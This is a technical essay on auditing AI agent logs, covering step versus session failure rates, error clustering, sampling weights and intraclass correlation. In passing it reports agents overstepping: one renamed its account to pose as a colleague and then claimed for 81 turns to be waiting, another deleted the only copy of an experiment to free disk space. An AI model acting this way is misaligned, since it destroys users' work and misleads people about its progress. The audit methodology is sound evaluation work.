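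Even if a single failed step always fails the session, a 1% step failure rate in 50-step sessions is compatible with any session failure rate from 1% to 50%. The rate is 1% if every step in the failed sessions failed, and 50% if no session has more than one failed step. The invented deployment is at the upper limit because each of its failed sessions contains exactly one failed step. A random sample of steps from a large log will rarely include two steps from the same session, so it gives almost no information about how failures cluster. Labelling more steps sampled this way makes *e* more precise but does not narrow the range from *e* to *eT*.

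In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens of text. Failures seem to be strongly clustered in certain runs. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop and rarely recovers. An average error rate per step would not describe either the profitable runs or the runs stuck in a loop.

In data from Khanal and colleagues, long tasks do go worse than the baseline predicts. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need. One model, Qwen3 30B, passed 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones gives a predicted pass rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, and the model passed 22.2% of the long tasks. But the researchers inferred the risk per step from short tasks, and long tasks may well contain harder steps. If so, the step failure rate is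 higher in long tasks, and the shortfall doesn't show whether step failures are correlated.

The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs, as Khanal and colleagues acknowledge. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same duration. They also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are presumably more likely to reach.

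Qwen3 30B is not typical of the ten models. Under the same fourfold assumption, eight of the ten are above the prediction for long tasks, though a few of those differences are small enough to be chance. When medium tasks are treated as two short ones, six of the ten are below the prediction, one of them very slightly, so the data show no clear direction overall.

### When one error leads to another

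Khanal and colleagues say the shortfall arises because agents tend to persist in a wrong move. This claim differs from the one about correlation at a fixed step rate, and good evidence supports it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 recorded runs on software-engineering, computer-use and science benchmarks. They had a correct-or-incorrect label for every step in the software-engineering and computer-use runs. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

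Part of this contrast must come from difficulty, since a hard task will produce several errors whether or not one causes the next. Wang and colleagues make this point about most of the published evidence. The closest thing to a direct test they cite is an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong outputs into a model's history and found that its later answers became less accurate.

The formula assumes that any wrong step fails the session. Under that rule, errors that cause more errors can't push session failures above the formula's prediction, as long as the formula uses the overall step failure rate. The first wrong step already fails the session, so later ones add failed steps but no failed sessions. The table below works this through using the figures from Rahman and colleagues, assuming for simplicity that every run has the average number of steps.

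| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 28 | 33 |
| Wrong steps after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong steps after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Wrong steps overall (calculated) | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Failed runs, from the formula | 74% | 98% |
| Runs with at least one wrong step | 57% | 83% |
| Failed runs, allowing for recovery | 16% | 68% |

An auditor who labelled isolated steps would find that 4.7% of the software steps were wrong, and the formula would convert this to a session failure rate of 74%. But only 57% of runs would contain a wrong step, because wrong steps cluster in the same runs.

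The last row no longer assumes that every wrong step makes the session fail. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent makes a mistake and still solves the task. They report that agents recovered in 72% of runs with a mistake in software engineering, where a failing test often exposes the error. In computer use, where agents usually noticed their mistakes but had less feedback to help fix them, they recovered in 19%. Using these recovery rates lowers the software figure to 16%. This row is only a rough illustration, because Rahman and colleagues call the contrast between domains directional, given their small samples. Even so, recovery matters most in the calculation, and a step failure rate does not include it.

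Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery can matter. A session is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean session has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, meaning the agent carries a wrong belief or a damaged file forward. A contaminated session has a 5% chance of failing for good at each step, but it may also recover and become clean again. If contaminated sessions never recover, about 10% of all sessions survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive, even though clean sessions pick up errors at the same rate. If every error were fatal, as in the usual conversion, fewer than 5% would survive.

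Those probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has yet estimated them for a deployed agent. In the model, if one mistake makes the next more likely, the agent has more trouble recovering from a contaminated session, and more of these sessions end in failure. To measure this effect, an auditor has to follow an error through the rest of its session and see whether the agent undoes it.

Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, and found that agents almost never recovered from an error. In 74 of the runs, the agents kept and reused a wrong belief or other faulty state. The earliest fault typically came about a fifth of the way through a run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Agents made responses such as retrying or making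 a new plan in 34 runs, but none fully removed the fault. No person has checked a sample of these annotations. Because the study included only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover in general.

### Failures that no single step shows

Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, then sent its question to somebody else. For its remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

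An auditor who drew one of those 81 turns at random would see an agent waiting for an answer and would have no reason to mark it as a failure. The turn is wrong because a message went to the wrong person much earlier. Anyone who reads the whole session will see the problem, but a step-level audit would probably record one or two failures among nearly a hundred good actions.

Checking only the last step of a session doesn't help much either. In 84.1% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step was correct when judged on its own. For example, an agent might write a tidy summary of work that an earlier mistake had spoiled.

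Some failures have no identifiable bad step. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if the agent commits to a decision, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. By this standard, in about 43% of the failed runs, the trouble built up gradually with no single turning point. An agent might make a series of defensible choices that together use up its time or drift away from the request. The formula counts a session as successful unless one of its steps fails, so it leaves out these failures.

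That 43% depends partly on how strict the definition is. A looser one would count more steps as bad, including many that did no lasting harm. Two annotators using the strict definition agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and almost as well on which step it was. Careless labelling is therefore unlikely to explain most of these cases.

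A failure can also lie in the final answer or in the software around the agent. Wan and colleagues found that 77% of failed runs on the 20-subtask chains in APIFlow-Bench had left the simulated service in the correct state. The agents had done the work but then reported a wrong value or left out a required field. This figure excludes two worlds that no agent passed. Nearly all of the runs with a correct final state came from two other worlds, so the percentage could be very different for other tasks.

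In a public collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found 26 runs, out of 58 from one system, in which the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the agent directing the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. They found the crashes by searching the raw text, so this result doesn't depend on the model that did their other annotations. A reader who labelled only the agents' actions would have had nothing to mark at the point where those runs ended.

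Reading isolated steps can also make an agent look worse than it is. If a coding agent breaks a test, sees the error message and repairs the code two steps later, its user may never know, and the session can be labeled a success even though it contains a failed step. This error doesn't reliably cancel out the opposite one, because how often agents repair their mistakes and how often they fail without making an obvious mistake both depend on the task.

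### False alarms multiply too

Suppose that an automated judge wrongly flags 0.1% of good steps, and that its false alarms are independent. The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected average about 84 steps. If the auditor counts a session as failed whenever the judge flags any of its steps, about 8% of good 84-step sessions will count as failures, compared with 67% of good 1,100-step sessions. The agent will therefore seem to fail mostly on long tasks even if it never fails.

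In the invented deployment, 5% of the heavy users' 50-step sessions fail. Even if the same judge caught every real failure, it would flag 9.6% of them. To keep false alarms below 1% of 84-step sessions, the judge could wrongly flag at most about one good step in 8,400. An auditor would need tens of thousands of hand-checked steps to confirm an error rate that low.

Current models are much less accurate than this on hard material. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to read whole runs and find the first mistake, if there was one. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the software-engineering runs that contained a mistake, but its published precision and recall imply that it also reported a mistake in about 55% of the runs that had none. A judge with independent false alarms on 2.8% of steps would wrongly flag about the same share of clean 28-step runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the clean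 runs, but it missed two thirds of the runs with mistakes.

A judge's errors probably cluster, as an agent's do. For example, an unusual coding style might cause several false alarms in one session and none in others. By the same reasoning as in the two-step table, clustering would leave more good sessions without any false alarm and bring the figure below 8%. It is hard to say how far below without checking the judge's verdicts on whole sessions, and an auditor who has to do that might as well collect session verdicts from the start.

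### Which labels to collect

If the audit's claim is about sessions, the reader should read each session from beginning to end and give one verdict on the whole, with enough context to tell whether the agent repaired its mistakes. An automated judge can still check the steps one by one, since this helped the judge in Mohammadi's support-desk test catch hidden faults. But the auditor should ask it for a verdict on the session and compare that verdict with a person's, instead of treating every flagged step as a failed session.

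The verdict on a session has to cover what the agent did along the way as well as the result. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. A keyword search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Some of the runs with unsafe actions still passed their benchmark's test. In one, the agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space. If an audit's failure rule covers this kind of damage, the audit should count such a session as failed even when the user got what they asked for.

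Reading whole sessions takes longer, so the auditor will get through fewer of them, but it is usually worthwhile. Even a small sample of session labels estimates the session failure rate directly, though with a wide interval. A large sample of step labels gives a narrow interval for the step failure rate, which may correspond to almost any session failure rate. If a reader has already labelled every step of the sampled sessions, the auditor can judge as a whole each session with a flagged step, along with a sample of those without one. This uses the existing labels without assuming anything about independence.

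Step labels remain the right basis for a claim about steps, such as how often a file deletion goes wrong. They also help locate the cause of a failure once a reader has judged the session a failure. The reader should then mark where the error entered, which may be well before it became obvious. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier than the step human annotators had called decisive, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption. The form should also let the reader leave the origin blank, since some failures have no single origin.

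An automated judge's answer about where a run first went wrong is best treated as a hint. None of the six models that Rahman and colleagues tested found the exact first mistake in more than a third of the failed software-engineering or computer-use runs. The best model came within three steps about half the time, which is often close enough to show an engineer where to start reading.

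## Drawing the sample from the logs that exist

A reader can judge a whole session only if the log records which steps belong to it, and some logs don't. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on both kinds of log. Thousands of customers run their own agents on Anthropic's models through its public API, which receives each request separately, and Anthropic cannot reliably join those requests into sessions. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow a piece of work in it from start to finish.

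For the API, Anthropic drew 998,481 single tool calls at random and had its model Claude rate each one in context. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and nearly half were for software engineering. These figures cover many industries, but they are all rates per action. In Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long the agent works before it stops (a median of about 45 seconds) and how often users interrupt it. Users with around ten past sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. An analyst can't calculate figures like these from isolated tool calls, because they depend on where each turn starts and ends and how many sessions the user has already had. But the Claude Code figures describe only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

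Anthropic warns that its API sample over-represents deployments that make many tool calls in a row. If software sessions made five times as many calls as other sessions, for example, half of all calls would come from a sixth of all sessions. Nobody can check the actual imbalance without session records. Anthropic could probably still give each customer equal weight. It excluded types of action that came from too few customers, so it must know which customer made each call. In a failure audit, though, that exclusion would hide a fault confined to one customer.

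Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, or about 1.7 sessions per person. The log links sessions to accounts, so Anthropic could base its intervals on the number of distinct accounts. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. An audit with the same gap would miss unattended sessions, where a failure may do more damage before anyone notices.

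### Where a session ends and who counts as one user

Even when logs link everything, studies define "session" differently. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud coding agents, belonging to 363,624 tasks. Each session is one run of the agent in answer to one request, which most other studies would call a turn. A task can include several requests about the same piece of work, so it is closer to what other studies call a session. Comparing failures per session in *AgentLogs* with those in another study would therefore mean comparing turns with sessions.

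The product's logging rules can also change. Of the 54,299 AgentLogs sessions from November 24 to December 8, 2025, 35,080 were requests for a code review, a type that is rare at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded these reviews as agent sessions. Those 15 days make up 3% of the study period but contain 8.5% of its sessions. If reviews fail more or less often than other work, a chart of monthly failure rates would shift that winter even though the agent hadn't changed. Counting sessions by day and type before drawing the sample is an easy way to catch such a change in logging.

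Sessions that users resume over several days are overrepresented if an auditor takes every session active on a given day. A session active on five days is five times as likely to be included as one that starts and ends on the same day. Assigning each session to the day it started solves this, but the auditor then has to wait for unfinished sessions to end or set a cutoff. Splitting sessions wherever the user was away for, say, eight hours also works for counting. But a mistake made before the break can cause a failure after it, so the reader still needs the earlier part.

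A session can also hold several tasks. If someone asks for nine unrelated things in one session, the agent has nine chances to fail, and counting the session as failed if any task fails will make this user's sessions look bad. When the audit is about tasks, the auditor can still sample sessions, but whoever reads them should mark where each task begins, label each task, and use the number of tasks as the denominator. Counting user messages is a poor substitute for counting tasks, since a message that corrects the agent continues a task instead of starting one.

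If a log lists each subagent's trace as a separate session, a job with three subagents appears four times and has four chances of entering the sample. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent used at least one subagent in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat. It is safer to attach subagent traces to the parent session and read them as part of it. Agents can also start entirely new sessions, in which a model writes the "user" messages. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, warns that these messages may look just like ones a person typed. A check of 100 messages from the study's most advanced user found no obvious mix-ups, so the problem was probably small there.

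Accounts don't match people exactly. When a team shares one account, its members look like a single heavy user, which raises the share of "users" who ever had a failure. The opposite happens when one person has several accounts. Zhu and colleagues count 43 people in the TraceLab data, of whom 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so 16 used both. An auditor with separate logs from the two products would count 59 users, and each of those 16 people would be twice as likely as the others to enter a random sample of accounts. If the auditor can match the accounts, it's best to merge them before drawing the sample.

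Where accounts can't be reliably matched to individual people, a project or an organization may have clearer boundaries. Tang and colleagues grouped their sessions by code repository and matched repository names to make sure none appeared in both of their sources. Grouping by repository doesn't fully separate users, because a person can work in several repositories and share them with other people.

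### Putting the definitions in writing

Auditors of medical bills have long dealt with nested records. Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people, samples a doctor's or hospital's past claims to estimate how much it overpaid them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, revised the rules for these audits in *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023). The sampling unit may be a single line on a claim, a whole claim, all of a patient's claims, all the claims from one day of treatment, or any other unit that suits the issue. CMS doesn't prefer any particular unit, but it requires the auditor to define the unit and write the definition down.

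The auditor then builds a sampling frame, the list of all units the draw could select. CMS requires enough documentation for someone else to rebuild the frame and repeat the draw, including the list of units, the records that make up each unit and any random numbers used. An agent audit can meet the same standard by saving a table of session identifiers with each session's user, organization, start time and number of steps, along with the code and random seed that produced the sample.

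Some records can't be assigned to any sampling unit. CMS lets auditors leave out claim lines that lack the information needed to assign them, and the estimated overpayment then covers only the units in the frame. This is reasonable when the aim is to recover a debt, because the omission usually favors the doctor or hospital. Leaving records out is riskier in a failure audit. If an agent tends to crash before the software writes a session identifier, the records without one will contain a disproportionate number of failures. The auditor should at least report how many steps were left out of the frame.

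The frame can also include units with no logs to read. Richards and colleagues kept sessions whose logs they couldn't find, and their published averages imply about 11,000 of these, a little under 2% of the total. When a Medicare provider doesn't supply the records for a sampled claim, CMS treats the whole payment as improper. A similar rule would be unfair to an agent whose logs were lost for unrelated reasons. It would be fairer to calculate the failure rate twice, counting the unreadable sessions first as failures and then as successes. If eight sessions in a sample of 400 are unreadable, the two rates will differ by two percentage points.

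### Why random steps come from long sessions

In the invented deployment, an auditor who draws a random user has a 10% chance of landing on a heavy user. The chance rises to 82% with a random session and 96% with a random step. Statisticians call drawing by session or step size-biased sampling, because a user's chance of being reached is proportional to how many sessions or steps they have. Rao (1984) traced the study of such distortions to Ronald Fisher's 1934 work on how researchers' methods of finding cases affect their estimates of how common those cases are.

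If a fraction *f*(*T*) of sessions have *T* steps, and the average session has *μ* steps, then:

chance that a random step comes from a session of length *T* = *T* × *f*(*T*) / *μ*

A given 50-step session is therefore five times as likely to be drawn as a given ten-step one. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 random steps and reads the whole session each one came from. The table gives the average result, first with every draw counted equally and then with each draw weighted by 1 divided by the number of steps in its session.

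| | Steps drawn | Draws from a failed session | Weight of each draw | Total weight | Weight of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 42 | 8.4 | 1/10 | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| Heavy users | 958 | 47.9 | 1/50 | 19.2 | 0.96 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 56.3 | | 23.4 | 1.80 |

Without weights, 5.6% of the draws come from a failed session, although 7.7% of all sessions failed. The unweighted figure is too low because long sessions in this deployment fail less often, and it would be too high if they failed more often. Dividing the weight of the failures (1.80) by the total weight (23.4) gives the correct 7.7%. This calculation is exact only if the auditor counts a session twice when two of the drawn steps come from it.

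The correction makes the estimate less precise because 42 draws from light users' sessions carry nearly half the weight of the failures. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 for 1,000 sessions drawn directly. The 1,000 steps give about the same precision as 420 random sessions, so there's little reason to draw steps if the log has a list of sessions.

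If the log doesn't link steps into sessions, the auditor can't calculate the weights. A request to a model usually includes the conversation so far, and Anthropic could see this history for the tool calls it sampled. The history shows how many steps came before each call but not how many came after.

A request with no earlier steps in its history should be the first of its session. Every session has exactly one first step, so a random sample of first steps is a random sample of sessions. In the invented deployment, 2.3% of all steps are first steps, which implies the correct average session length of 42.8 steps. Anthropic might be able to use such a sample to estimate what share of sessions, rather than tool calls, are for software engineering. But a first step doesn't show whether the session later failed.

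A step in the middle of a session can look like the first one. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the agent's software replaces most of it with a summary, a process called compaction. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of TraceLab sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions. Subagents also often start with a fresh history. An auditor would need to recognize both cases, or long sessions would again have several chances of being selected.

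### Inclusion probabilities and weights

Weighting by 1 over session length is a special case of a general rule. A unit's inclusion probability is the chance that the unit enters the sample, and its weight is 1 divided by that probability. A session with a 4% chance of selection has a weight of 25, because it stands for itself and 24 others like it. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general method for estimating totals from samples with unequal probabilities. To estimate a failure rate, the auditor divides one estimated total by another:

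failure rate = sum of the weights of failed sessions in the sample / sum of the weights of all sessions in the sample

For readers who want the theory, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sampling from finite populations* lists the main textbooks, including Lohr's from 2010.

CMS notes that unequal probabilities can make some designs more efficient. *Unequal probability sampling* states as a lemma that, when the sample size is fixed, the inclusion probabilities of all units in the frame add up to the sample size. If the probabilities in a plan don't, the plan contains an error.

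The next table applies four designs to the invented deployment, each with about 400 sessions to read. The last two columns give the standard errors of the pooled rate, whose true value is 7.7%, and the user-averaged rate, whose true value is 18.5%. These standard errors don't include the correction for drawing from a finite log, which would lower some of them by up to a tenth.

| Design | Chance of a light / heavy user's session | Weights | Standard error, pooled | Standard error, user-averaged |
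|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 random sessions | 4% / 4% | 25 / 25 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 40 random users, all their sessions | 4% / 4% | 25 / 25 | 1.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 200 random users, two sessions each | 20% / 0.49% | 5 / 205 | 2.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 light and 200 heavy users' sessions | 11.1% / 2.4% | 9 / 41 | 1.4 points | 2.6 points |

#### Random sessions

The auditor lists all 10,000 sessions and picks 400 with a random number generator. Every session has the same weight, so the share of failures in the sample directly estimates the pooled rate. This method is the natural choice for a release decision.

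Sessions from the same user may well resemble one another, but that doesn't invalidate the calculation. CMS notes that claims from one doctor may also be correlated, but if the auditor draws them separately, selecting one gives no information about the outcome for another. The ordinary standard error is therefore correct for estimates about this month's log, though it can still be too small for estimates about next month, when different users might bring different kinds of work.

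The sample is much less useful for learning about users. To estimate the user-averaged rate, the auditor divides each session's weight by the number of sessions its user ran. On average, only 72 of the 400 sessions belong to light users, who make up 90% of all users, so the estimate has a standard error of 4.2 points. The auditor can't estimate the ever-failed rate, because the sample contains only a session or two from most of its users. Reading may also be slow, since nearly every session from a light user involves an unfamiliar person and project.

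#### Random users with all their sessions

Here the auditor draws 40 of the 1,000 users and reads everything they did that month. A session enters the sample whenever its user does, so it has the same 4% chance as before. The auditor can therefore calculate both the pooled rate and the user-averaged rate without weights. This is the only design of the four that gives the ever-failed rate directly. The auditor can also learn each user's project once, read many sessions quickly after that, and see whether a user's failures have a common cause.

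The number of sessions to read is hard to predict. The sample will contain four heavy users on average but could easily contain one or seven, so the number of sessions will be between 160 and 640 in about 95% of draws. Precision also depends on how alike each user's sessions are. In the invented deployment, one failure doesn't make another more likely for the same user, so the standard error of the pooled rate is only moderately higher than with random sessions. With real users, it could be much higher.

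#### Random users with a few sessions each

Limiting the number of sessions per user makes the workload predictable. Suppose the auditor draws 200 users and reads two random sessions from each. A light user has only two sessions, so the auditor reads both if that user is drawn, and each session has a 20% chance of being read. A heavy user has 82, so the chance for each is 20% × 2/82, or 0.49%.

An average sample has 360 sessions from light users, of which 72 failed, and 40 from heavy users, of which two failed. The unweighted failure rate is 74 out of 400, or 18.5%, which is the user-averaged rate. With weights of 5 for light users' sessions and 205 for heavy users' sessions, the estimated number of failures is 72 × 5 + 2 × 205, or 770 out of 10,000 sessions. That is 7.7%, the pooled rate. An auditor who forgot the weights and reported 18.5% as "the share of sessions that fail" would overstate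 it by a factor of 2.4.

This design suits an audit of what a typical user experiences. It estimates the pooled rate poorly, because one more failure among the 40 heavy sessions would raise the estimate by about two percentage points. The best number of sessions per user depends on how similar a user's sessions are and how long it takes to understand a new user's work, so two is just an example.

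Researchers sometimes cap the number of sessions per group to get more variety. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) started from a pool of 716 real coding sessions, about 31% of which came from a single repository. The researchers took one session from each repository in turn, up to four per repository, until they had 100 sessions from 41 repositories. A repository with only one eligible session always contributed it, while the largest contributed at most four of roughly 220. Weights could correct for these unequal chances of selection, but not for the exclusion of sessions with fewer than six turns, which had no chance of selection. The sample suited the researchers' purpose, which was to find varied starting points for testing agents, but the share of failures in it wouldn't be a sound estimate of the share in the pool.

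#### Separate samples of heavy and light use

Stratifying means dividing the frame into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate sample from each. The auditor could list the 1,800 sessions of light users and the 8,200 sessions of heavy users, and draw 200 from each list. Compared with drawing 400 sessions at random from the whole frame, this raises the standard error of the pooled rate only slightly, from 1.3 to 1.4 points, and lowers that of the user-averaged rate from 4.2 to 2.6. It also gives a reasonable estimate for each group, which is often what the company most needs.

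Stratifying by use is worthwhile whenever an audit will report both rates, or when a small group of users accounts for most of the sessions. It gains little if only the pooled rate matters. In the invented deployment, even the best split, about 115 light and 285 heavy, would lower the pooled rate's standard error only from 1.33 to 1.25 points.

Stratifying can also make the workload predictable when the auditor reads all of each sampled user's sessions. Drawing 36 light users and four heavy users always gives 400 sessions. The groups must be based on something the auditor knows about every unit before reading, such as a user's number of sessions in the log. Real users won't fall neatly into two groups, so the auditor has to choose a cutoff, but a poor choice only makes the estimate less precise, as long as the weights match the draw.

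### Drawing organizations in proportion to size

Sometimes the auditor can't start from a list of all sessions or users, because each organization keeps its logs on its own servers and has to give permission to read them. Or the person reading the logs may need an hour with someone at each organization to understand what the agent is supposed to do there. In either case, it makes sense to draw organizations first, then users within them, then those users' sessions.

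If every organization has the same chance of selection, a small sample may easily miss the largest customer, which could hold a fifth of all sessions. Selecting organizations in proportion to their number of sessions makes this less likely. Suppose an auditor wants four organizations from a service with 10,000 sessions, where one customer runs 2,000 sessions and another runs 200. The large customer gets an 80% chance of selection and the small one 8%. If the auditor then reads 50 random sessions at each selected organization, each session at the large customer has an 80% × 50/2,000 chance of being read, and each session at the small one has an 8% × 50/200 chance. Both equal 2%, so all sessions can be weighted equally.

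The same cancellation works with users in between. Let *S* be the number of sessions in the whole log. The auditor draws *m* organizations in proportion to their sessions, then *u* users in each organization in proportion to theirs, then *k* sessions at random from each user:

(*m* × organization's sessions / *S*) × (*u* × user's sessions / organization's sessions) × (*k* / user's sessions) = *muk* / *S*

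In the invented deployment, drawing ten organizations, five users from each and two sessions per user gives a sample of 100 sessions. Every session in the log has a 1% chance of being drawn, found by multiplying the chances of drawing its organization, its user and the session itself. For a light user's session this is 50% × 2% × 100%, and for a heavy user's it is 50% × 82% × 2.4%. Horvitz and Thompson expected their schemes for drawing with unequal probabilities to be useful at the first stage of designs like this one.

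Very large and very small units need special treatment. If the auditor wanted seven users per organization instead of five, the formula would give each heavy user an impossible selection probability of 115%. The usual solution is to include such users automatically, set their selection probability to 100% when calculating weights, and draw the rest from the remaining users. A user with only one session can't supply two, so the auditor might combine very light users into small groups before the draw.

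The sizes don't have to be up to date. If the auditor draws organizations using last month's session counts, the selection probabilities are still known exactly, and weights based on them keep the estimate correct even if some customers have since grown. But sessions will no longer have equal chances of selection, so the auditor can't skip the weights. A customer that joined this month had no sessions last month and would have no chance of selection, so new customers need their own stratum.

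This design suits pooled rates and audits in which access to each customer is hard to arrange. Its weakness is that the results depend on a few organizations. If one of the four has misconfigured a tool, a quarter of the sample may fail for that reason alone, and reading more sessions there won't help. When there are only 20 customers, as in the invented deployment, it may be better to include them all and read fewer sessions from each.

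### Reading part of a very long session

Whichever design the auditor uses, a few sampled sessions may be very long. In the TraceLab paper's data, about one session in 100 has more than 1,400 tool calls, and reading one of these carefully could take days.

If the audit is about steps, the reader can label a random sample of the session's steps and adjust the weights. Suppose a session had a 4% chance of selection and contains 1,200 steps, of which the reader labels 60 at random. Each step had a 0.2% chance of being labelled (4% × 5%), so each labelled step has a weight of 500. If a short session had the same 4% chance of selection and the reader labelled all of it, each of its steps has a weight of 25.

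Scattered steps are hard to judge, so drawing whole turns is usually better. Zhu and colleagues found that 99% of turns had at most 113 tool calls, so even a long turn is manageable to review. From a session with 150 turns, an auditor could draw 15 at random, giving each turn a 10% chance of selection within the session. The reviewer should still see the user's earlier messages and, if the software compacted the conversation, the summary that the agent was working from.

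Checking a random sample of steps doesn't work for a verdict on the whole session. In the invented deployment, a reader who checked ten random steps in each heavy user's 50-step session would find a failed session's one failed step only 20% of the time, and would measure a failure rate of 1% instead of 5%. Multiplying by five would give the right answer, but only because every failed session in this example contains exactly one failed step, whereas in a real log the number is unknown.

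A better option is to put the longest sessions in their own stratum, draw only a few, and read those completely. If that is still too much to read, the auditor can leave the longest sessions out and say so. Leaving out the longest 1% of sessions can change the pooled session failure rate by at most one percentage point. It could distort a step rate much more, because those sessions contain a large share of all steps.

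## Measuring how alike failures are within a user or organization

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how strongly a user's sessions tend to fail or succeed together. An auditor needs a rough estimate of it before deciding how many users to sample and how many sessions to read from each.

### What the number means

The ICC is the share of the total variance in failures that lies between clusters. With users as the clusters:

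ICC = variance between users / (variance between users + variance within users)

If a failed session counts as 1 and a successful one as 0, and a share *μ* of sessions fail, the total variance is *μ*(1 − *μ*), or 0.09 at a 10% failure rate. The ICC is the share of this variance that lies between users. The variance between users is the variance of their true failure rates, which are the rates they would have over a very large number of sessions. If every user has a true rate of 10%, the ICC is 0. If every session fails for one user in ten and no sessions fail for the others, the ICC is 1. If half the users have a rate of 5% and half have 15%, the variance between users is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the ICC is about 0.03.

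An ICC of 0.03 looks negligible, yet half of those users fail three times as often as the other half. Chatfield and Farewell (2020), in *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence*, warn that measures of this kind can be unintuitive. It may help to use an equivalent definition, which *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* gives as the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. For failures, this leads to two simple formulas:

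chance that a session fails if another session of the same user failed = *μ* + ICC × (1 − *μ*)

chance that a session fails if another session of the same user succeeded = *μ* − ICC × *μ*

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the difference between a session's chance of failing when another session from the same user failed and its chance of failing when that other session succeeded. With a 10% failure rate and an ICC of 0.10, those chances are 19% and 9%.

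### Estimating it from labelled sessions

The usual estimator comes from one-way analysis of variance. It compares the observed variation in failure rates between users with the variation expected from chance alone. Suppose a reader has labelled five sessions from each of six users.

| User | A | B | C | D | E | F | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sessions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 of 30 |
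| Failure rate | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

1. The between-user mean square, *B*, starts from the gap between each user's rate and the overall rate. Square each gap, multiply it by the user's number of sessions, add up the results and divide by the number of users minus one. Here that is 5 × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.16) / 5, or 0.24.
2. The within-user mean square, *W*, starts from each user's rate times one minus that rate. Multiply by the user's number of sessions, add up the results and divide by the number of sessions minus the number of users. Here that is 5 × (0 + 0 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.24) / 24, or 0.15.
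3. With *n* sessions per user, the estimate is (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*n* − 1)*W*). Here that is 0.09 / 0.84, or about 0.11.

The estimator subtracts *W* because even users with identical true rates would show different observed rates over five sessions. Without the subtraction, the ICC would be too high.

Thirty sessions are far too few for a reliable estimate. If user F had seen four failures instead of three, the estimate would be 0.31. Without user F, it would be −0.11. A negative estimate means that the users' failure rates differ less than they normally would by chance, and an auditor can usually treat it as zero.

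When users have different numbers of sessions, *n* in the last step becomes (*N* − Σ*nᵢ*²/*N*) / (*m* − 1), where *N* is the total number of sessions, *m* is the number of users and *nᵢ* is the number of sessions from user *i*. This adjustment doesn't help if heavy and light users fail at different rates. On the whole log of the invented deployment, the estimator gives about 0.17, but the correlation between two sessions of a randomly chosen user is 0.013, or 0.047 if users are weighted by their number of sessions.

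The estimator assumes that random variation is about the same in every user's sessions. In the invented deployment, its estimate of that variation comes mostly from heavy users, whose sessions rarely fail and so vary little. It then counts the larger random variation among light users as real differences between them. Estimating the ICC separately for heavy and light users avoids this. In this example, both values would be close to zero, because all users within each group have the same true failure rate.

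### Users inside organizations

Two sessions can share a user, or they can come from different users in the same organization. Splitting the variance into three parts gives a correlation for each case:

same user = (variance between organizations + variance between users within an organization) / total variance

different users, same organization = variance between organizations / total variance

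Sessions from the same user share both a user and an organization, so their failures are normally more strongly correlated than failures in sessions from different users in the same organization. *Inter-doctor variations in the assessment of functional incapacities by insurance physicians* uses the same two measures, one for clients of the same doctor and one for clients of different doctors in the same office.

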